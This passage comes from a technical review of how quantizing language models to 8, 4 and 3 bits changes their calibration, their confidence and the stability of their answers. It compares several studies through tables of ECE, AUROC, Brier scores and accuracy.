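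The 6% in BBQ's low band is harder to explain by a small disturbance. An entropy of 0.33 over three options means the top option has a probability of roughly 0.88 or more, so changing the answer takes a shift of about 2 in log-odds. Quantization must have shifted some scores that far in some of the 50 models.

Individual answers changed, but the distribution of entropy had similar medians and quartiles before and after quantization. Individual entropies moved in both directions, by up to about 0.25 in BBQ, Credit and StereoSet. Hua and colleagues conclude that quantization redistributes uncertainty without systematically raising or lowering it. But entropy changes little near a tie. Raising one answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 on a two-option question lowers scaled entropy only from 1 to 0.97, so the distribution of entropy could look stable even with the 10 points of overconfidence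 in the noise model.

Using 8 bits caused considerably less disturbance than using 4. Entropy changes varied two to three times as much with 4-bit round-to-nearest as with the 8-bit version. Hua and colleagues also counted how often a dataset's bias score for a category such as age or gender changed significantly. The rate was 2% at 8 bits and between 9% and 13% for the four 4-bit methods. Their statement that 4-bit models show 4 to 6 times more behavioral changes is based on these rates, so it applies to whole-group scores, not single answers.

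Hua and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty causes the changes. They fine-tuned the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, on half of 5,322 BBQ questions and kept the other half for testing. One kind of training rewarded the "can't be determined" option over the stereotyped one, which made the model less uncertain. The other raised the entropy between those two options. After the tuned models were quantized to 4 bits with round-to-nearest, more answers changed where training had raised uncertainty, and fewer where it had lowered it.

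An earlier abstract of *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* describes this as causal evidence. The full paper is rightly more cautious, because fine-tuning may have altered other properties of the model, such as how sensitive its scores are to rounding. The experiment also covers only one small model, one dataset and one quantization method, and Hua and colleagues picked its six social groups because the answers for those groups had changed unusually often or rarely.

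### Direct tests of the margin

The noise explanation also predicts how much more often uncertain answers change. If the noise added to the margin is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, an answer with margin m changes with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 50% when the margin is zero, 16% at σ, 2.3% at 2σ and 0.1% at 3σ.

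*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested this on eight reward models, which score responses so that a system can choose the better of two. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, 89% to 100% of the changed decisions had an original margin below 2σ. In the 8-billion-weight model with NF4, only 7% of comparisons were that close, and every changed decision was among them. The margin also predicted well which decisions would change, with an AUROC of 0.93 on a standard benchmark.

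The bell curve itself was less accurate. It overestimated the number of changes in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%. It underestimated the number for some language models that Shewale and colleagues used to judge which of two responses was better. In the worst case it predicted that 24% of decisions would change, but 38% did, including many with margins of 3σ to 5σ. A low margin is therefore good evidence that an answer is fragile, but answers with high margins can also change.

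Quantization changes fewer decisions in larger models because fewer of their decisions are close calls. With NF4, 25% of comparisons were within 2σ in the smallest model (0.6 billion weights), against 7% in the 8-billion-weight model, and the share of changed decisions on the benchmark fell from 6.8% to 1.2%. Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models, but they compared sizes by significant changes in whole-group bias scores, which can stay the same while individual answers change.

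The noise model assumes that the disturbance is unrelated to which answer is right. Shewale and colleagues' results suggest that this is only roughly true. Among close calls, wrong decisions mostly changed 1.5 to 3 times as often as right ones. In the smallest model with round-to-nearest, 31% of the wrong decisions and 16% of the right ones changed. Because 82% of those close calls had been right before quantization, the model still lost 332 right decisions and corrected only 137 wrong ones. Right decisions were also more stable than their margins alone predicted, so the simple noise model probably overstates how much overconfidence quantization creates.

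This account is not specific to rounding, and other disturbances seem to act similarly. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) used an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B to answer multiple-choice questions and tested whether a second, disturbed copy could reveal its errors. They scored each answer by the probability that the second copy gave to the options the 8-bit copy had not chosen. With a second copy rounded to 4 bits, this score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.55. With copies that instead had random noise as large as the rounding error added to their weights, the AUROC averaged 0.60 over three draws, ranging from 0.53 to 0.65.

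In the same study, quantizing to 3 bits changed the model too much to count as a small disturbance. The 3-bit copy was right 25% of the time, about the same as guessing. It disagreed most with the 8-bit copy's confident answers, because its own probabilities were nearly uniform, and these are furthest from probabilities that strongly favor one option. Even at 4 bits, with groups of 128 weights, half of this small model's answers differed from the 8-bit copy's.

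### Room to move and noisy sorting

Two effects can make uncertain answers look more affected than they are.

One reason is that a probability near 1 has little room to move. With two options, a small shift d in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)d, which shrinks as p approaches 1. Proskurina and colleagues saw the smallest changes in confidence where the original model was most confident, but this would be expected even if quantization disturbed every question's scores equally. The same caution applies to *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer, but They Do Not* (2026), which reports a correlation of 0.92 between the original model's entropy at each token and the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities there. For two options and a small shift, KL divergence is about ½p(1 − p)d², so it would be larger at uncertain tokens even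 if d were the same size everywhere.

Researchers need to compare shifts in log-odds to find out whether quantization disturbs uncertain questions more. If margins shrink in proportion to their size, the scores behind confident answers move more than those behind uncertain ones. The confident answers stay the same because they start with larger margins.

The second effect comes from sorting questions by a noisy score. Suppose that each time a model's log-odds on a question are measured, they come out at 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. In the first run, half the questions get a confidence of 0.82 and half get 0.62. In a second run, both groups average 0.72. The uncertain group seems to have gained 10 percentage points and the confident group seems to have lost 10, though the model is unchanged.

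How much noisy sorting matters depends on how confidence is measured. Option probabilities vary little between runs. Blagojevich and Sunderland gave 2,400 questions to two models that choose from fixed options. Changing only the software, the batch size or the server instance changed at most 16 of the 16-bit answers (0.7%), while quantizing to 8 bits changed 21 to 51 and quantizing to 4 bits changed 84 to 139. Noisy sorting therefore probably explains little of the pattern in Hua and colleagues' data. It is a bigger problem when confidence is measured by agreement among repeated samples. If the true agreement is 0.7, an estimate from ten samples has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

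A simple safeguard is to run the original model twice, sort the questions by its confidence in the first run, and compare the quantized model with the second run. Sorting by the quantized model's confidence is a mistake even when scores don't vary between runs, because that confidence already includes the effect of quantization.

### Differences between subjects

If quantization mainly changes close calls, it should affect subjects with more of them more strongly. Shewale and colleagues found that quantization changed up to 13% of decisions on deliberately misleading comparisons, compared with a low single-digit percentage on easy chat. In Hua and colleagues' BBQ results, the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B gave biased answers about 10 percentage points less often for questions about short people and 7 points more often for questions about men, although only 64 questions concerned short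 people.

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, looked at confidence by subject. He gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 3,000 trivia questions in its 16-bit form and in a 5-bit format, and used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as confidence. His main measure was the M-ratio, which divides how well confidence separates right from wrong answers (meta-d′) by how well the model performs the task (d′). A value of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the model's performance would lead one to expect. He also computed AUROC:

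| Subject | M-ratio, original | M-ratio, quantized | AUROC, original | AUROC, quantized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arts | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| Science | 1.44 | 1.35 | 0.643 | 0.619 |
| Geography | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| History | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.672 | 0.669 |

Arts went from first to last in the ranking of subjects by M-ratio. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two M-ratio columns, but the published values give −0.20. The ranking by AUROC did not change. He concludes that quantization left discrimination intact and that the M-ratios moved because d′ changed by different amounts in different subjects. For arts, the change in d′ explains at most half of the shift in M-ratio, because meta-d′ changed by about as large a factor.

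The M-ratio results are weak evidence that quantization did anything. The measure becomes unstable when d′ is low, and for science it was below 0.5 in both versions. Cacioli also sampled the answers with randomness, so two runs of the same version would differ too. His paper gives science an M-ratio of 0.79, the lowest of the four subjects, in an earlier 5-bit run on other questions. In the table, the same 5-bit format puts science first. (Elsewhere the paper says that arts came last in both runs, which contradicts this.)

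The AUROC results are inconclusive. With 581 to 956 questions per subject, each value has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the changes of up to 0.04 and the matching order could both be due to chance. Testing one model in one quantized format also isn't enough to determine whether confidence shifts unevenly across subjects.

A more practical way to find the subjects at risk is to count the questions where the original model's top answers are nearly tied. *Sirius-Tiamat* recommends getting this count by computing the model's margins on a sample of real traffic. A team can do this for each subject separately and without knowing the right answers.

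## What happens when the model picks from given options

When a model chooses from fixed options, quantizing it to 4 bits usually makes its calibration a little worse, though in a large minority of tests calibration stays the same or improves. Much of the harm occurs because the quantized model gets more answers wrong but stays about as confident as before. With 8-bit weights, accuracy and confidence usually change very little.

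The signed gap (average confidence minus accuracy) makes the studies easier to compare. If an overconfident model loses accuracy, its gap widens unless its confidence falls at least as much. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of this gap, so the gap can also be used to check reported ECE values.

### Thirteen models at 4 bits

In the earliest of these studies, Proskurina and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize 13 models to 4 bits and tested them on six benchmarks of reading, science and everyday reasoning. The models were five sizes of BLOOM (560 million to 7.1 billion weights), six sizes of OPT (125 million to 13 billion), Mistral-7B and the first LLaMA-7B.

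The models were badly overconfident before anyone quantized them. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. On this benchmark, the four models with about 7 billion weights had an average confidence of 96% to 97% but were right only 46% to 61% of the time. The arrows show the change from the original to the quantized model, in percent:

| Model | Original accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence on wrong answers | True-label probability |
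| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.49 | 96.26 → 96.30 | 95.64 → 95.62 | 46.24 → 45.23 |
| OPT-6.7B | 50.51 | 96.51 → 96.50 | 95.57 → 95.55 | 50.37 → 49.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.30 | 96.85 → 96.89 | 95.02 → 95.13 | 61.14 → 59.73 |
| LLaMA-7B | 56.94 | 96.80 → 96.48 | 95.34 → 95.13 | 56.83 → 53.69 |

Full-text scoring, which multiplies the probabilities of an ending's tokens, probably explains much of the overconfidence. If each of 30 tokens is 10% more probable in one ending than in the other, the first ending is about 17 times as probable, which gives a confidence of about 95%.

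The probability assigned to the correct answer fell significantly in all four models, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Average confidence in the chosen answer changed little. Only LLaMA's changed significantly, falling by 0.3 points, and Mistral's rose slightly, even on wrong answers. The paper's caption nonetheless describes the quantized models as less confident in both right and wrong answers.

The fall in true-label probability mostly reflects lost accuracy. A model that puts nearly 100% on its choice gives the correct answer nearly 100% when it is right and nearly 0% when it is wrong, so its average true-label probability is close to its accuracy. In the original models, the two differ by less than 0.3 points. LLaMA-7B's calibration error rose from 37.8 to 41.9. Its confidence was almost unchanged, so a drop in accuracy of about 4 points would explain nearly all of that rise.

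After quantization, calibration error fell by 0.5 points for BLOOM-560M on HellaSwag, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it rose by 0.8 points for Mistral and 1.3 for BLOOM-3B. As the previous section described, confidence changed most on answers where the original model was least confident.

Confidence moved much more on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The answers are single words, so the original models' average confidence was only 64% to 76%, which leaves more room for change. Having two options also makes it possible to recover each quantized model's accuracy from the published averages. When the model is wrong, the true label's probability is 1 minus the confidence, so

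average confidence − average true-label probability = share wrong × (2 × average confidence on wrong answers − 1)

For the quantized LLaMA-7B, this gives a share wrong of 0.0747 / 0.271, or 27.6%. Five of the 13 models show how varied the results are, again in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Signed gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-2.7B | 60.2 → 55.3 | 63.7 → 63.7 | +3.4 → +8.3 |
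| OPT-350M | 57.7 → 54.2 | 67.5 → 63.0 | +9.8 → +8.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 75.1 → 72.4 | 75.8 → 69.0 | +0.7 → −3.5 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 59.1 → 59.7 | 70.6 → 73.3 | +11.6 → +13.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.6 → 82.7 | 76.2 → 76.8 | −7.4 → −6.0 |

OPT-2.7B became much more overconfident because its accuracy fell while its confidence stayed the same. OPT-350M lost both accuracy and confidence, so the gap between them barely changed. LLaMA-7B's confidence was close to its accuracy before quantization, but the model became underconfident afterward. Mistral was already underconfident, and a small rise in confidence brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. One quantizer on one benchmark therefore produced most of the patterns that later studies disagree about.

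For two-option benchmarks, the calibration errors that Proskurina and colleagues report are less reliable than their evidence on average confidence, because the errors don't fit the other results. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, LLaMA-7B's signed gap was 16 points and its UBCE, which binned ECE never exceeds, works out to 23. An ordinary ECE would have to lie between those values, but the reported error is 45. On XStory, which asks for the right ending to a story, the reported error is 5, below the signed gap of 18 points.

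### When accuracy falls and confidence stays

Khan and colleagues give the clearest example of overconfidence through lost accuracy. They rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B to 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits with round-to-nearest. The models answered 300 questions from each of four benchmarks, with the options in eight different orders:

| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
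| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | 67.6% | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| 0.6B | 8 | 48.7% | 67.0% | 0.183 | 0.68 |
| 0.6B | 6 | 51.2% | 67.9% | 0.167 | 0.69 |
| 0.6B | 4 | 35.1% | 68.3% | 0.332 | 0.56 |
| 0.6B | 3 | 25.4% | 76.7% | 0.514 | 0.50 |
| 1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | 91.4% | 0.240 | 0.78 |
| 1.7B | 8 | 67.0% | 91.0% | 0.240 | 0.78 |
| 1.7B | 6 | 68.3% | 92.6% | 0.242 | 0.78 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 61.8% | 90.2% | 0.284 | 0.75 |
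| 1.7B | 3 | 26.6% | 61.7% | 0.351 | 0.50 |

In every row, ECE equals the signed gap between confidence and accuracy to within rounding, so a change in ECE can be split into changes in those two quantities. At 4 bits, the smaller model's ECE rose by 15 points, of which 14.3 came from lost accuracy and 0.7 from higher confidence. The larger model's ECE rose by 4.4 points because it lost 5.6 points of accuracy but only 1.2 points of confidence.

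The smaller model's confidence also became a much poorer guide to which answers were right, with AUROC falling from 0.69 to 0.56. One likely reason is that the 4-bit copy had begun to answer by position. It chose A 78% of the time, whichever option was listed there, so a high probability for A was weak evidence that the option was correct. The original model had a milder preference for D, which it chose 40% of the time.

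At 3 bits, both models were about as accurate as guessing, but the smaller one became more confident and the larger one less confident. Average confidence therefore can't be used to tell how badly quantization has damaged a model.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the harm came from rounding specifically or would come from any disturbance of that size. They replaced the 4-bit rounding error with random noise of equal strength. With noise, ECE was lower than with rounding for the smaller model (0.224) and higher for the larger one (0.319). The smaller model's results varied considerably between two draws of noise, so the comparison doesn't show that rounding is especially harmful.

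These results come from two very small models and the simplest quantizer. Better methods such as GPTQ and AWQ lose less accuracy at 3 and 4 bits, so a 15-point rise in ECE is not typical of 4-bit models.

### Eight models on nine benchmarks

In a broader test, Yang and colleagues evaluated eight instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, on nine benchmarks, for a total of 72 settings. They quantized each model to 4 bits with NF4 and with several versions of GPTQ that differed only in the quantization sample.

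Across ten quantized versions, the share of settings that got worse was:

| Measure | Share of the 72 settings worse than the original |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 76% to 85% |
| ECE | 58% to 74% |
| NLL | 64% to 85% |
| Brier score | 78% to 86% |

If quantization had no effect on ECE, about half the settings would look worse by chance. With 72 independent settings, chance could plausibly produce anything from 39% to 61%. The lowest result, 58% for GPTQ with WikiText (text from Wikipedia) as its quantization sample, is within that range, and NF4's 67% is above it. The true range is wider, because the settings share models and benchmarks and so aren't independent. Even so, all ten versions made ECE worse more often than better.

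Average ECE changed little. Across the four versions for which Yang and colleagues report it, the change ranged from 0.9 points better to 1.5 points worse, depending on the version and benchmark group. Counting the settings that got worse can make quantization look more harmful than it is, because a trivial increase counts as much as a serious one.

The figures for right and wrong answers help explain why some versions did worse than others. The table covers the six benchmarks on which every question has an answer. "GPTQ with quiz questions" used random question-and-answer text as its quantization sample. The last two columns are calculated from the first three and are approximate, because the first three are averages over 48 settings.

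| Version | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Signed gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 72.3% | 84.2% | 70.7% | 80.5% | +8.2 |
| NF4 | 69.5% | 83.5% | 71.0% | 79.7% | +10.2 |
| GPTQ with quiz questions | 68.8% | 80.6% | 68.2% | 76.7% | +7.9 |

Both quantized versions lost about 3 points of accuracy. With NF4, confidence barely changed, so the models became more overconfident, and average ECE rose by 1.5 points. With GPTQ, confidence fell about as much as accuracy, and ECE rose by only 0.2 points.

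NF4 nonetheless stayed closer to the original model than GPTQ did. It agreed with the original on 86% of answers, more than any GPTQ version, and its average confidence shift over all nine benchmarks was 1.9 points, compared with 3.2 to 5.8 for the GPTQ versions. A quantized model that keeps the original's confidence but loses accuracy will show a small confidence shift even though it is more overconfident than the original.

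After quantization, confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well. On these six benchmarks, the original models' confidence was 13.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the quantized models the difference was 11.9 to 12.5 points, depending on the version. On the other three benchmarks it shrank from 11.3 points to between 10.5 and 11.2. The decrease was consistent, but part of it may come from the change in which questions the models got right.

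### Holding the answers fixed

In the studies so far, quantization changed both the answers and the confidence. Zhong and colleagues separated the two. Each model chose up to seven answers per question from the listed options, seeing its earlier answers each time. Every model, original or quantized, then scored its confidence in every answer in the combined pool. Because all the models scored the same answers, any change in error had to come from the scores.

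They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B, quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ and bitsandbytes, on ARC-Challenge (a harder set of science questions) and CommonsenseQA. They took confidence from P(True) and from a number the model stated after seeing alternative answers. With two error measures, this gave 48 comparisons, and quantization increased the error in 41 of them.

Half of those comparisons use UBCE, which can improve just because a model has become more confident. On the Brier score alone, quantization increased the error in 21 of 24 comparisons. The changes ranged from −2.5% to +48.3%, relative to the original's score:

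| Model | Quantizer | ARC, P(True) | ARC, stated | CommonsenseQA, P(True) | CommonsenseQA, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | bitsandbytes | +21.1% | +3.1% | +17.1% | +1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | +23.6% | +48.3% | +7.7% | +24.2% |
| Mistral-7B | bitsandbytes | +1.7% | +1.6% | +3.0% | +2.3% |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.7% | −1.2% | −2.5% | +0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | bitsandbytes | +4.9% | +0.5% | +1.8% | +3.6% |
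| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ | +24.0% | +3.6% | +36.4% | +6.6% |

A 20% increase would raise a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.24. By that standard, several of the Llama and Qwen results are substantial, while Mistral barely changed. The Brier score alone doesn't show whether calibration or discrimination got worse.

This design has drawbacks too. A deployed model usually scores only its own answers, but much of the pool came from other models. Zhong and colleagues also downloaded their quantized models from several publishers instead of making them under the same conditions. In their model list, the original Qwen2.5-7B is the instruction-tuned version, but the bitsandbytes copy is the base version. If the list is right, the four Qwen results for bitsandbytes mix the effects of quantization and instruction tuning.

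### Studies that found little harm, or improvement

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) concluded that quantization has only a minor effect on calibration. Singh and Sajjad used bitsandbytes to quantize Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to 8 and 4 bits. They tested the models on five datasets covering reading, common sense, toxic language and film reviews. They used the full training set for the film reviews and between 1,838 and about 10,000 examples for each of the other four datasets. These tests are larger than those Yang and colleagues used, so small samples are less likely to explain the weak effects.

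Adaptive calibration error rose in some cases and fell in others. At 4 bits, Llama-2-7B showed no clear pattern, and Phi-2 stayed about the same or improved. At 8 bits, Llama-2-7B improved consistently, but Phi-2's results were erratic. The two Qwen models got worse or stayed the same, while Mistral tended to improve. This partly matches Zhong and colleagues' results, in which Mistral barely changed and Qwen usually got worse.

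Singh and Sajjad found some large changes that their average results don't show. On toxic language, 4-bit quantization lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy by 14% and its confidence by 13%. Because these losses were similar, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy barely changed, so calibration error could stay steady while the model became much less useful. Mistral-7B's confidence fell by 10% on HellaSwag at 4 bits. If the model was overconfident there, as Proskurina and colleagues found with their scoring method, the drop would improve its calibration, but a system with a fixed confidence threshold would still behave differently.

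*When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* offers another possible improvement.

A 2026 study of biomedical text classification tested BioMistral, a version of Mistral trained on medical papers. With one prompt template, its ECE fell from 0.104 at 16 bits to 0.063 at 4 bits, while its accuracy stayed similar. A second, instruction-tuned model lost 0.7 points of accuracy at 4 bits, and its ECE rose slightly. The paper reports no intervals for the calibration figures and rightly does not treat either change as reliable.

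The largest set of improvements comes from image classifiers. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tested ten models such as CLIP, which compare an image with a list of written labels and turn the similarity scores into probabilities. Of 20,160 test runs with weights and layer inputs both at 8 bits, nearly 40% had a lower ECE than the original model, and 8.5% also had higher accuracy.

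Whether quantization improved or worsened calibration depended on the training data and the quantization method. Models trained on curated collections of images and captions often became better calibrated, while ECE rose by 49% in models trained on LAION, a noisier collection from the web. Quantizing finished models usually made calibration worse, especially when the researchers quantized the part that reads the labels. When they continued training with quantization in place, ECE fell by 5% on average.

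Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that quantization noise dampens overconfidence in the models trained on curated data. But they also report that the curated models they examined started out underconfident, while the LAION models started out overconfident. A simpler explanation is that quantization may have raised confidence in both groups, which would improve calibration in the curated models and worsen it in the LAION models. They didn't test that explanation, and these classifiers don't generate text, so the result mainly suggests that the effect of quantization depends on whether a model was overconfident or underconfident beforehand. Language models can also start out either way. Mistral, for example, is underconfident on BoolQ.

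### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from using different metrics. When Yang and colleagues applied two metrics to the same models and questions, the Brier score got worse in 78% to 86% of settings and ECE in 58% to 74%. A loss of accuracy or discrimination tends to raise the Brier score, but it raises ECE only if confidence fails to adjust. Zhong and colleagues relied on the Brier score and UBCE, and Proskurina and colleagues emphasized true-label probability, which falls when accuracy falls. Singh and Sajjad used adaptive calibration error and found the least harm.

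Sampling noise is large enough to explain many of the small changes. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, the same unquantized BioMistral with the same prompt had an ECE of 0.117 on 2,000 examples and 0.151 on 200. That 3.4-point difference is more than twice the largest average change Yang and colleagues report.

Khan and colleagues' results show the effect of bit width most clearly, because they changed nothing else. Going from 16 to 8 bits moved ECE by at most 0.1 points and going to 6 bits by at most 1.5, while going to 4 bits raised it by 4.4 and 15 points. The larger changes at 8 bits came from other methods. Singh and Sajjad's 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17% of its accuracy on film reviews, and Bouguerra and colleagues saw large changes in both directions. Bouguerra and colleagues rounded layer inputs as well as weights, and the 8-bit mode of bitsandbytes also rounds most inputs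 while the model runs. Quantizing to 8 bits therefore doesn't guarantee the stability that Khan and colleagues found when they rounded only the weights.

No 4-bit quantizer was consistently best. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, GPTQ raised the Brier score by an average of 22% for Llama and Qwen, compared with 7% for bitsandbytes, but GPTQ did slightly better than bitsandbytes for Mistral. In Yang and colleagues' tests, NF4 raised ECE more than GPTQ did when GPTQ used quiz questions as its quantization sample. Changing only that sample to WikiText increased GPTQ's average confidence shift from 3.7 to 5.8 points, so results for 4-bit GPTQ also depend on the sample.

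Quantization seems to change larger models less, but the evidence is uneven. In Khan and colleagues' tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model degraded much less at 4 bits than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Proskurina and colleagues found that the distance between the original and quantized models' probabilities for the true label was smaller in larger BLOOM and OPT models, though LLaMA-7B changed more than other models of its size.

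Zhong and colleagues' results for six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, are too mixed to support their claim that the harm persists at every size. UBCE improved in 4 of the 12 comparisons, including both at 0.5 billion weights. For the 7-billion model with GPTQ, it rose by 24% in this test but fell by 1.6% in their main results, which used the same benchmark and confidence source. Such a large difference between two versions of one measurement makes any trend with size hard to trust.

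The measured change in confidence can depend as much on the benchmark as on the model. Quantization lowered LLaMA-7B's average confidence by 6.8 points on BoolQ and 0.3 points on HellaSwag. HellaSwag's long endings had already pushed confidence close to its maximum, where even a sizable change in the scores has little effect on it. A team that tests only on a benchmark like HellaSwag could wrongly conclude that its model's confidence is stable.

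### Tests in which accuracy held

The results where accuracy barely changed are the most relevant to someone choosing a quantized model, who would notice a large loss of accuracy anyway. On BoolQ, accuracy changed by less than 1 point in 7 of Proskurina and colleagues' 13 models, and in those 7 the signed gap rose or fell by at most 2 points. Khan and colleagues' 8-bit and 6-bit models also kept their accuracy, apart from a small unexplained gain at 6 bits, and their ECE and AUROC stayed close to the original model's.

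Yang and colleagues' results can't settle the question, because accuracy fell in most of their settings and their summary pools those settings with the rest. Much of the increase in ECE they found may therefore come from lost accuracy.

Stable accuracy still does not guarantee stable confidence. Mistral-7B's confidence on HellaSwag fell by 10%, but Singh and Sajjad do not report a large loss of accuracy there. Zhong and colleagues' results are a stronger warning, since the answers were identical for every model and the Brier score still rose by more than 20% in 6 of 24 comparisons. But they measured P(True) and stated confidence, which require the model to judge an answer, rather than the probability of the chosen option. Stable accuracy is therefore more reassuring for a system that uses option probabilities than for one that asks the model how sure it is.

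## What happens when the model writes its own answer

When a model writes free text, quantization can change both the answer and the model's confidence in it, because each token depends on the ones before it. Most studies that compare a model with its 4-bit copy find that the copy's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the original's. The exception is a small vision-language model. After quantization, its token probabilities were much less reliable indicators of whether an answer was right, and it often stopped stating its confidence. There is less evidence for free-text answers than for multiple-choice questions.

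### How a disturbance reaches each score

Averaging token entropy over an answer cancels some disturbances and dilutes others. If the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the entropy is 0.50 nats. A shift of 0.4 in log-odds changes that to 0.41 or 0.58, depending on its direction. Over 20 such tokens with independent shifts, the average would typically be off by about 0.02. Shifts in the same direction don't cancel, so if quantization flattens every distribution, the average entropy also rises.

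Averaging can also hide a change that matters. In a 20-token sentence that names a city, perhaps one or two tokens decide whether the answer is right. If the entropy at one of them rises by 0.4, the average rises by 0.02.

Once the two models choose different tokens, their averages are computed over different texts. *RATIO* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem for reasoning models. The quantized model writes a solution, and both models then assign a probability to each token in it, given the same preceding text.

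*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy. To compute it, the system samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, which a second model usually judges. It then adds up the probabilities in each group, rescales the totals to sum to 1, and computes −Σ p ln p over the groups. A simpler version counts the answers in each group instead of adding up their probabilities.

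In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered "Saudi Arabia" five times and named five other countries once each. If every answer counts equally, Saudi Arabia's share is 0.5 and the semantic entropy is 1.50 (using natural logarithms). Weighting the answers by probability raises that share to 0.89 and lowers the entropy to 0.52, because each repeat adds the answer's high probability again.

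If quantization shifts probability between two wordings of the same answer, semantic entropy stays the same. A shift between different answers changes it, but a few samples give only a rough estimate of the change. The model gave "Saudi Arabia" a probability of 0.58. If quantization lowered that to 0.50, the expected count in ten samples would fall from 5.8 to 5.0, but the count typically varies by about 1.6 by chance, so the effect would be visible only over many questions.

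The counting version also underestimates the true entropy when there are few samples, as McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. If quantization made a model produce more kinds of rare wrong answers, ten samples would miss some of them, and the measured increase in entropy would probably be too small.

A stated number hides most small disturbances and exaggerates the rest. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a formula that makes this easy to see. After the model has written "0.", the formula takes the probability P(d) of each possible next digit and computes an expected confidence:

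c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

Suppose the digit 9 has a probability of 0.55 and 8 has 0.45, so c is 0.905. A shift of 0.4 in log-odds against the 9 swaps the two probabilities and lowers c to 0.895. A model that always writes its most probable digit would switch from 9 to 8, a drop ten times as large as the 0.01 drop in c. If the 9 had started at 0.90, the same shift would not have changed the written digit.

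*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that, even when the answers are identical, how stated confidence and token probability are compared can also affect which one looks better.

### Comparing models of equal total size

Ayadi and colleagues ran the largest study of free-text answers. They quantized four Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion weights, to between 2 and 8 bits. Their six main methods were bitsandbytes, GPTQ, AWQ, HQQ, Quanto (a general-purpose library) and AQLM (a method for very low bit widths). With two further methods, this gave 63 model versions.

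Each version answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, CoQA (conversations about a passage) and the multiple-choice CommonsenseQA. The models generated answers with some randomness and stopped after 20 tokens. Ayadi and colleagues then repeated the tests with questions altered in 15 ways, such as by adding typos, slang or emoji, at two intensities. The tests took 5,859 runs in total.

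The study measured discrimination by the AUROC of average token entropy, counting lower entropy as higher confidence. It also computed a Brier score for each token, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary and the token in the reference answer. Unlike a Brier score for whole answers, this score penalizes a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference.

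Accuracy rose steadily with total bits (the number of weights times the bits per weight). For a given total, 4-bit models were the most accurate, and 3-bit and 2-bit models did worse. Reliability peaked at medium-sized 4-bit models and fell for larger ones. Only the 2-bit models kept getting more reliable with size.

This comparison holds total bits equal, so the 4-bit model has four times as many weights as the 16-bit one. For example, Qwen3-32B at 4 bits and Qwen3-8B at 16 bits both take up about 15.3 gigabytes. The comparison is useful for choosing a model to fit a fixed amount of memory, but it doesn't show whether quantizing a given model to 4 bits improves or worsens its confidence.

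The original Llama models' results on unaltered TriviaQA questions show how such a peak could appear even if quantization did nothing. The last two columns use the models' rounded sizes:

| Original model | Accuracy | AUROC of entropy | Billions of bits at 16-bit | Billions of bits at 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 33.8% | 0.683 | 16 | 4 |
| 3B | 54.9% | 0.722 | 48 | 12 |
| 8B | 69.1% | 0.715 | 128 | 32 |
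| 70B | 72.8% | 0.503 | 1,120 | 280 |

If every 4-bit copy had the same AUROC as its original, the 4-bit 3B model would score 0.722 with 12 billion bits, while the 16-bit 1B model would score 0.683 with 16 billion. The 4-bit models would seem more reliable for their size in bits, and their AUROC would peak at the middle sizes and drop sharply at 70B.

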